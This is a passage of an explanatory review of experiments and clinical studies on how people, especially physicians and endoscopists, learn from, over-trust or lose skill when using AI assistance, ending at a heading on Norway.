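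Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, however. A physician who saw one or two of her three untreated patients recover would have underestimated the drug, and across many physicians these errors should roughly cancel. Physicians could also have checked the label better by comparing only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in each group (19 of 27 and 12 of 17).

The physicians' error about the useless drug is harder to excuse. The average physician left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which was good evidence that patients didn't need the drug. Yet physicians rated it almost the same as the effective drug, even though the rate of recovery without treatment was 70% rather than 20%. They seem to have paid little attention to patients who recovered without treatment, and may have judged the drug by the number of recoveries that followed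 treatment, about 16 in one group and eight in the other.

### Explanations and objections

Vinas and colleagues suggest that three tendencies worked together. Automation bias led the physicians to accept the label. Confirmation bias led them to use the drug mainly where they expected it to work, so the evidence they gathered was one-sided. They then saw many treated patients recover, which produced a "causal illusion", a belief that the drug had caused the recoveries.

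Consistent with this, physicians who gave the useless drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients rated it more highly for them (a correlation of 0.57). But the same correlation would appear if physicians who already believed in the drug gave it to more patients. Physicians' attitudes to AI, which the researchers measured only in the first experiment, had no clear effect on how often they gave the drug.

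Vinas and colleagues take a more charitable interpretation seriously. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have strong reasons not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. If they assumed that it drew on thousands of patients, it would have been reasonable not to abandon it on the evidence of 60 patients.

That could justify some of the difference between the two groups' ratings. It doesn't explain why physicians thought the useless drug worked, because the label only ranked patients by sensitivity and the instructions had described the drug as unproven.

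The task was also very unlike clinical practice. The physicians had no patient histories, examination findings or colleagues to consult, and could only give the drug or withhold it. The researchers relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors. Doctors might notice more when treating real patients, although they would rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

Neither experiment had a group without labels or a group with labels from a human expert, so we can't tell how much of the result depended on the labels coming from an AI. The physicians also rated the drug only at the end, so we can't rule out that they started with more faith in the label and were slowly losing it.

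### When people find out whether the AI was right

Other experiments have found much better learning, though with lay people and simpler tasks. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI that misstates its confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's choice of the most numerous colour and its stated confidence, and judged whether the choice was right. They then found out immediately whether it was. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

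| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI within 50 trials. But when the AI's confidence was reversed, 44% of the group failed to learn to correct for it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

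Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much they respond to its confidence. After each trial, they compare v with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both numbers in proportion to the error:

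b ← b + α(g − v)

w ← w + β(g − v) × log(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α and β set the size of each adjustment. People started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, so when the AI reported 80% confidence, they thought it had an 83% chance of being right. If it was then wrong, someone with both learning rates at 0.1 would lower that estimate to 79%. In the reversed group, those who learned ended with a w of about −2.15, which means they had come to treat higher confidence as a sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong. Those who didn't learn ended with a w of about zero, because they had stopped believing the AI's confidence but had not discovered that it was reversed.

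These participants had an easier problem than the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. The participants found out whether the AI was right regardless of their own answers, and they had nothing else to learn. The physicians never saw how a treated patient would have done without the drug.

Without feedback, people may not learn at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, facts and logic, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

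When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they were persuaded 67% of the time by an assistant that had been consistently right and 21% of the time by one that had been consistently wrong. Without this feedback, the consistently right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time. Students in an earlier test of the questions had answered only 47% correctly, so participants had little chance of noticing the errors from their own knowledge. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence that the assistant was wrong.

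Five conversations are very few, and an assistant that is always wrong is unusually easy to detect with feedback. A clinical system that is right nine times in ten would be harder to judge. Many clinicians are also more like the participants who got no feedback, because they often never hear what happened to a patient.

It is unclear whether people learn differently from an AI's record than from a person's. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of outcomes and told them that the sequences came from an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A good record raised people's expectations most when they thought it belonged to a human. In conversations, however, Jones and colleagues found that language models gained more from a good record than human advisers did.

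### Learning about the system from the cases it handles

A doctor who uses an AI for only some cases learns about it from those cases alone. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied what follows if she also assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI, an assumption they call human projection.

In their mathematical model, someone assigns easy and hard tasks to either humans or an AI. She knows how able the humans are and has to learn how able the AI is, but she treats its ability as a single quantity. If the AI beats humans on hard tasks, she concludes that it must beat them on easy ones too. If it does worse on the tasks she gives it, she stops using it. So she never settles on using the AI for one kind of task and humans for the other, even when that would be best. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because she then sees nothing that could change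 her mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux used school mathematics problems to test whether people learn when an AI is wrong. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or the AI and saw whether the one they picked succeeded. They then chose which should handle future problems of each type.

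When the AI had a name and was presented as human-like, 55% of participants made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used it for everything. These groups had fewer than 60 people each. In an earlier, larger sample, overuse fell similarly but the share of participants making the best choice did not rise, perhaps because they had misjudged which problems were hard for people.

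Many people learned where the AI was better, but a good number in both groups were still wrong about this after 60 decisions. Clinicians might make the same mistake if a system that recognises rare diseases impressed them so much that they stopped checking its answers on common ones.

People can also trust an accurate system too little. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. When a parent had asked about car seats, for instance, an answer about baby food reduced trust more than an answer about where to install the seat. Yet the chatbot was highly accurate overall, and a strange mistake was no better evidence against it than an understandable one. A doctor might similarly reject a good system after one error that no colleague would make.

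### Does experience bring beliefs to the truth?

The models of Noti and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues assume that doctors eventually learn a test's true weight through practice. The false label in Vinas and colleagues' experiments is much like a test with a true weight of zero. After 60 patients, the physicians still gave it considerable weight, though without ratings from the start, we can't tell whether they had learned to give it less.

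Li and Steyvers' participants fit the assumption far better, at least when the AI's confidence was simply too high or too low. The dipstick results also fit it, if they are explained by experience rather than teaching. So the assumption looks reasonable when the outcome arrives soon, doesn't depend on the doctor's decision, and can be compared directly with the advice. It looks doubtful for treatment advice, because acting on the advice changes the outcome.

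Showing the physicians the false label more often might have taught them very little, because the label also steered their treatment each time they saw it. Physicians might learn more if the system left the label off for some patients, so that they treated the two groups alike and could compare them afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians.

By a rough calculation, a physician who gave the effective drug to half of her "highly sensitive" patients would learn as much about its effect from 30 of them as she would from about 74 if she treated nine in ten. But she would also treat 12 fewer of those 30, and about six fewer would recover. Few doctors would accept that to improve their own learning, and a clinical trial could test the label for all doctors at once.

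## Experiments on skill after the assistance is removed

The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had the false label for all 60 patients, so the experiments don't show how they would have treated the next patient without it. To find out what people have learned from an AI, researchers have to test them after removing it.

### Separating learning from help

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign participants to practise with or without the AI. Everyone then does the same new cases alone, without the AI. If one group does better, the likely reason is the difference in how they practised.

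These experiments need a group without AI, because people improve with practice anyway. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial with 211 students in which one study session without AI raised test scores by about one standard deviation. Having an AI during the session increased that gain by roughly a quarter. Testing only the AI group, before and after the session, would have made the AI's effect look nearly five times as large as it was.

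An AI has a tutor effect if people who practised with it do better alone than people who practised without it. It has a tool effect if people get better results while using it. A system can have a large tool effect and no tutor effect. For example, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

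### Learning to diagnose lung cancer

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, measured both effects in medicine. They taught 336 medical novices, averaging about 23 years old, to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a large teaching hospital in China. After training, the novices diagnosed 30 scans. The researchers randomly assigned 84 novices to each of four groups, which had AI during training, during the 30 scans, during both or during neither. The AI outlined the suspicious nodule, listed seven measurements such as its volume, and gave a probability that it was malignant.

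| Share of the 30 scans diagnosed correctly | No AI during the scans | AI during the scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in training | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in training | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Only the people in the left-hand column worked alone, so the difference between them is the tutor effect (He and colleagues call it a "trainer effect"). It was 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct diagnosis in 30 scans. The margin of error is 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The tool effect, along the top row, was 7.7 points. A study that compared only AI throughout with no AI at all would have found a gain of 13.5 points, but could not have shown how much of it would remain once the AI was off.

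Training with the AI also changed which mistakes novices made when they later worked alone. They correctly cleared 67% of the benign scans, compared with 57% for novices who had trained without it, but caught 75% of the cancers, compared with 79%. The difference in cancers caught could be due to chance, but a hospital that is most concerned about missed cancers might not consider the result an improvement.

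Training with the AI also made novices 5.8 points better at using it, and practically all of that gain came from accepting correct advice. When the AI was right, novices who had trained with it disagreed with it on 15.5% of scans, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. When it was wrong, both groups overrode it about two times in three. He and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the novices had learned when to follow the AI and when to override it, but their figures mostly show novices following it more.

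In a second analysis, He and colleagues count the AI as predicting cancer only if it gives a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, the novices who had trained with the AI overrode wrong advice more often, 81% of the time compared with 71%. But the standard is strange, because an AI that gives a 90% chance of cancer counts as having predicted a benign nodule, and a novice who agrees with it and diagnoses cancer counts as having overridden it.

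Even the best group did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone, since it was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

The first experiment tested only what people learned from AI in training, so He and colleagues ran a second, with 240 other novices, to test what people learned from using it on the job. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans. Everyone did the next 15 alone, and this group got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had AI. The group that had used AI caught more cancers and also raised fewer false alarms, so they had not simply become more cautious about diagnosing cancer.

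This tutor effect is much larger than the one in the first experiment, and it came from ordinary use of the tool. A third group trained with a simpler AI that showed only the nodule and the probability of malignancy. They scored 82.4%, so novices can learn something from an AI that gives an answer without explaining it.

Novices who learn from the same AI might also make the same mistakes, which would make a second opinion less useful. He et al. checked this by grouping people's answers into simulated committees of three that decided by majority vote. Training with AI raised the accuracy of committees working without it by 2.8 points, only slightly less than the 3.2 points for individuals.

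### Smaller studies of trainees

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) shows much less about learning than its title suggests. Eight radiology residents in Italy scored the severity of Covid-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, using a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 images without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. They made smaller errors with the AI and agreed with one another more (the correlation between their scores rose from 0.67 to 0.81).

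The researchers randomly assigned the images, but not the residents, to the three conditions, and every resident worked in all three. The study had no group that trained without AI and no test after the AI was removed. The improvement is therefore an effect of using the tool, and the study can't show whether any resident's own skill improved or declined.

Savardi and colleagues also examined cases where the AI was badly wrong. The residents' errors grew as the AI's error rose from two points to three, but levelled off at just under three points when the AI's error was larger. The researchers see this as resilience. It may be, but each image appeared in only one condition, so we don't know how well the residents would have scored the same difficult images alone.

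*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes two studies that compared AI-based training with ordinary training for medical students. Students who practised with AI on 100 hip X-rays became better at finding fractures, and students with low initial scores improved most. Students who practised with AI on 15 chest X-rays did no better than the comparison group. The number of cases may explain the difference, but the chest system also had the harder task of detecting many different problems, and it was less accurate.

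### Learning the system's mistakes

People can also learn an AI's errors, which is called mis-skilling. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. They asked students and online volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive, and for the other half it was negative. Everyone practised the rule first and had to show that they could apply it.

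Some participants then saw an AI's label above each sample. The AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark cells and 60% light. These samples were a little harder than most, but people working without the AI misjudged only about one in twenty. In two of the experiments, the researchers switched the AI off partway through.

Vicente and Matute repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), this time with an AI that was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. They added a group that never had AI, and warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates for samples with 60% dark cells.

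| Participants | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, longer second phase: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, longer second phase: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026: AI, then alone | 35% | 24% |
| 2026: AI with a warning, then alone | 32% | 15% |
| 2026: alone throughout | 4% | 6% |

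In all three comparisons, people who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it, although most had noticed that it made mistakes. Even people who had first done the task nearly perfectly on their own made as many errors as the others once they started using the AI.

The participants may have been slow to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a false rule from it. People who had used the AI tended to apply its mistaken label to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which fitted neither diagnosis. This supports the second explanation, but the AI had given that label to 40 of the 60 samples, so they may just have come to favour the more common answer when they were unsure.

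The warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI's bad advice. It seems to have reduced how much of that advice they carried over, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in the last phase of that experiment could be due to chance. In another of the 2026 experiments, warned participants made about half as many of these errors once they were working alone (14%, compared with 28% for unwarned participants).

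These findings all come from one laboratory and one very simple task, but a different team has found something similar. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. Over 300 rounds, their own judgements became more biased. None of these experiments tested clinicians, who would have years of experience to counter a system's mistakes.

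### Giving up sooner

Experiments outside medicine give a better idea of why help can leave people worse off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction trials, some participants had a chatbot with access to each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems they lost the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

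In the first trial, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and almost anybody could solve three with a chatbot. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak students in the AI group.

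In the second trial, Liu and colleagues used a short initial test to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is the more believable estimate. In both trials, the difference in skipped problems was about half the size of the difference in problems solved. A good part of the harm may therefore have come from people giving up rather than forgetting how to add fractions. Nobody paid them for correct answers, and they had just lost a helper that made the task easy, whereas a doctor whose system goes down has better reasons to keep going.

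Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group that had no chatbot. But people who had the chatbot and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Not using a chatbot can't have made them better at fractions, so these groups probably differed from the start, even though their scores on the opening test were similar. The results therefore don't establish that asking for answers harms learning and asking for hints doesn't.

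Liu and colleagues describe a school experiment by Bastani and others that provides better evidence on hints. The researchers, not the students, decided who got which kind of help. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, but a version designed to guide them did less harm.

### Software engineers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined people learning a new skill. The researchers asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

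The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI group was not clearly faster, partly because some of its members spent so long writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an engineer most needs to check an AI's work. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

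The researchers watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How the engineer used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write the code | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
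| Did some of the work, then relied on it more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

The engineers who asked for explanations or concepts learned about as much as those without AI, while those who handed over the work learned much less. Only the first group in the table scored clearly higher than the engineers without AI. The 26 people were spread over six groups, so a typical group had about four members. They also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may have learned more because they were keener. The researchers had told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, which gave them little encouragement to stop and learn.

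The trial with 211 students found gains where this one found losses, but in both, the results varied with how people used the AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains were concentrated among students who had used the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text lost their advantage once it was removed. The students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the apparent learning may have been cheating.

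### Teaching chess grandmasters

Most people in these experiments were beginners or were doing simple tasks. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to use AlphaZero to teach something new to four of the best chess players in the world. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, had learned chess by playing against itself and was far stronger than any human.

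Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal workings for patterns that guided its play over several moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI could learn it and use it to choose better moves. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern. In one, most strong players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

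The grandmasters first chose their own moves, then studied AlphaZero's, then tried more positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its moves than before. Nobody explained the patterns in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the examples.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it can't prove much. The players may have improved because they had warmed up or realised that the answer would be a surprising move. Still, the study is some evidence against the idea that only beginners learn from AI. He and colleagues also cite research in which professional Go players made better decisions in tournaments, where they had no AI, after studying the moves of a program that outplayed humans.

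### Why some experiments found gains and others losses

The evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that people learn if they think before they see the AI's answer. The grandmasters' results fit it, and Savardi and colleagues' residents said they would prefer to have the AI after forming their own view. But the novices in the lung cancer experiments learned even though they saw the scan and the AI's estimate together. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people who had to choose first learned no more than people who got only right-or-wrong feedback.

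It may matter more whether people still have to work out an answer themselves at some point. Liu and colleagues' participants could copy an answer without reading the problem. In the study by He and colleagues, novices had to make their own diagnoses from CT scans, and the top performers won a cash prize. The researchers think having to do this work is why their results differ from those of trials that found losses of skill. Gajos and Mamykina's participants did learn from explanations without answers, which also left them something to work out. The cash prize may also have contributed to the difference, and no experiment has separated its effect from that of the task.

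The studies also differed in feedback. In the fraction trials, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People who copied the chatbot's answers were rarely wrong, so they would have seen few corrections, in addition to missing the practice. Vicente and Matute's participants had no feedback once the main task began, so if they had learned a false rule, nothing corrected it.

How much people learn from an AI may also depend on how accurate they are without it. The systems in the first lung cancer experiment and in Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments were both right five times out of six. The novices in the lung cancer experiment were right about only two-thirds of the scans by themselves, so they had a lot to gain from the AI. Vicente and Matute's participants were nearly always right by themselves, so they had little to learn from the AI except its mistakes. If this explanation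 is correct, the same system could be good for training first-year residents and bad for training specialists. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by giving one system to both groups and then taking it away.

### How long the effects last

Most of these tests came soon after the practice, often within minutes. In the trial with 211 students, however, the researchers tested everyone again after a week. By then both groups had forgotten some of what they had learned, and the students who had used AI were still ahead, but by a smaller margin.

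These experiments are mainly about people acquiring a skill, so they bear on never-skilling and mis-skilling. A test of deskilling would involve taking doctors who are already skilled, giving some of them AI for months or years, and then testing them all without it. None of the experiments described here did that. Longer trials are possible, since He and colleagues cite a field experiment by Autor and others that followed people drafting patents with AI for three months. A hospital would find such a trial harder to run, because some of its doctors would have to work without a tool that might be helping their colleagues' patients.

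## Colonoscopy before and after AI: studies that disagree

Colonoscopy comes closest to such a trial. Many hospitals have used AI for some patients and not for others, so researchers can track how well skilled doctors perform without it. Teams in Poland, Japan and Norway have done this and reached different conclusions.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. She is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and usually removes any she finds. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Some of the missed adenomas never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist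 doesn't recognise them.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps with the second problem. A neural network analyses the video in real time and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. She still has to steer the camera and look behind the folds of the bowel, because the software can only mark what the camera shows.

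The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines set a minimum of 25%, and some recommend aiming for 35%. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a run of younger patients can make a good endoscopist look worse.

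### The benefit while the software is on

Randomised trials have mostly found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate. In a review of 44 trials, the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Results from everyday practice have been less encouraging. During a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with AI and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using the software.

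A much larger study of everyday practice did find a benefit. The US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 that continued as usual. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports the results from about 334,000 colonoscopies by 816 endoscopists. The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. After adjustment, having the devices raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22% (margin of error 15% to 28%).

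Endoscopists with high and low initial detection rates benefited about equally. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that, among those who started below 40%, 55% of the group with AI later reached that level, as did 20% of the comparison group. The 20% gives a rough idea of how many would have reached it without AI. The devices made no clear difference to the detection of other lesions, such as sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer.

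The study measured performance only with the devices on and did not test the endoscopists without them afterwards. Dominitz and colleagues say that the risk of deskilling remains undetermined.

### A decline in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had joined a randomised trial of AI in bowel-cancer screening. From late 2021, the AI software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers reviewed the records of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists had performed without AI, in about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

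Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

On days when the AI was on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). This rate was somewhat higher than on days when the AI was off, but no higher than before it was introduced.

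Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. This would be a change in attention more than a loss of skill. They also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much so quickly. They use this argument to dismiss other effects of time, but it also makes it hard to believe that the AI had eroded those skills.

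In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who rely on the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining. That could be a sensible division of labour while the software is running, but it would leave endoscopists less able to spot polyps when the software is off.

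### Other explanations for the decline

The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. That would have lowered detection both with and without AI, and both later rates were below the original 28.4%. In the later period, detection was 2.9 points higher on days with AI than on days without it. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for that difference runs from about −2 to 7 points, so the study doesn't establish that the software helped.

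The mix of patients probably changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, about a month after the AI arrived. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists for diagnostic colonoscopies, and the number in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less urgent cases.

The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was missing for 37% of patients. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the article whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to a day without AI. Sánchez also mentions the season, since the study compared autumn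 with winter.

The records didn't include withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. If the endoscopists hurried after the change, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing skill.

The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two points. The highest rate at any centre, 39.7%, fell by 12 points. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the physician Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck, and a more ordinary one tends to follow. This effect, regression to the mean, would produce the same pattern without any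 deskilling.

It is also unclear whether the decline harmed anyone. The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies both before and after the AI was introduced. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards. Those numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they suggest any adenomas the endoscopists missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

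Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. One of their hypotheses is that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI when the same endoscopists work both with and without it. If using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, the patients examined without AI get a worse examination than they would have had before. The Veterans study is evidence against this fully explaining the benefit, because its comparison facilities didn't have the devices and detection still improved at the facilities that did.

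### Three years at a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline. From 2021 to 2023, one Japanese hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The same endoscopists worked with and without AI. The researchers matched each patient who had AI with a similar patient who didn't, which left 2,356 patients in each group. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

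The researchers called endoscopists "high detectors" if their ADR before AI had been at least 25%, and "low detectors" otherwise. They followed each group with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total that rises when an endoscopist finds an adenoma and falls when she doesn't. A steady rise means she is finding adenomas more often than the standard requires.

Both groups improved with AI. Without it, the high detectors' curve climbed faster over time, and the low detectors' curve didn't change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term AI use doesn't deskill endoscopists.

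That is too strong, because every endoscopist had access to AI and we don't know how they would have developed over three years without it. If high detectors would have improved even more, the study would have missed that loss. The study matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which didn't necessarily make the 2023 patients similar to those in 2021. The 2,356 unassisted colonoscopies across 53 endoscopists average only about 44 each over three years, which is not much data for tracing anyone's learning. The editorial also points out that the research team included developers of the software.

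The study provides some evidence against the idea that AI harms the best endoscopists most. Regression to the mean should have pulled down the endoscopists with high detection rates, as it may have done in Poland, but they kept their higher rate.

### Finding more adenomas and preventing cancer

In the journal letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that endoscopists in the Japanese data also found more large adenomas, more high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software distracts endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

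Henry and East think that the adenoma detection rate predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully an endoscopist inspects the bowel. If they are right, the rate would become a worse guide to patients' safety, because software that points out tiny adenomas could raise it without making anyone more careful.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave the numbers.

| Found | With AI | Without AI |
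|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |
| Rate of advanced growths overall | 4.1% | 4.7% |

The percentages in the first two rows can't all be shares of patients, because 79 out of 2,356 is 3.4%, not 4.6%. They fit if they are shares of all the growths endoscopists found, which would be roughly 2,400 with AI and 1,700 without. In that case, finding more small adenomas with AI lowers the percentage that are high-grade. The number of high-grade adenomas was nearly the same, 72 with AI and 79 without.

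The overall difference in advanced growths could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cancers is less likely to be. If both groups had been equally likely to have a cancer found, a split as uneven as 16 to 31 would happen about 4% of the time. But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and an endoscopist is unlikely to overlook something that large because the AI has drawn a box around something else. Okumura's team think it more likely that the groups differed in some way the matching didn't capture.

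Nobody has yet shown directly that AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer. A guideline panel of the American Gastroenterological Association estimated that the software would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AGA Guideline Paradox*. The panel had so little confidence in the evidence that it made no recommendation for or against using it. Siddique says that an earlier draft had been in favour, and that the panel changed it after public comments.

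GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a newer analysis of US health records. With AI-assisted colonoscopy, the rate of interval cancers (those that appear between one colonoscopy and the next) was nearly half the earlier rate. But the analysis compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*. Because it compared two periods rather than colonoscopies with and without AI, other improvements in colonoscopy may have contributed to the drop. A large randomised trial in Europe is now measuring the effect on cancer cases and deaths.

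### Taking the software away in Norway

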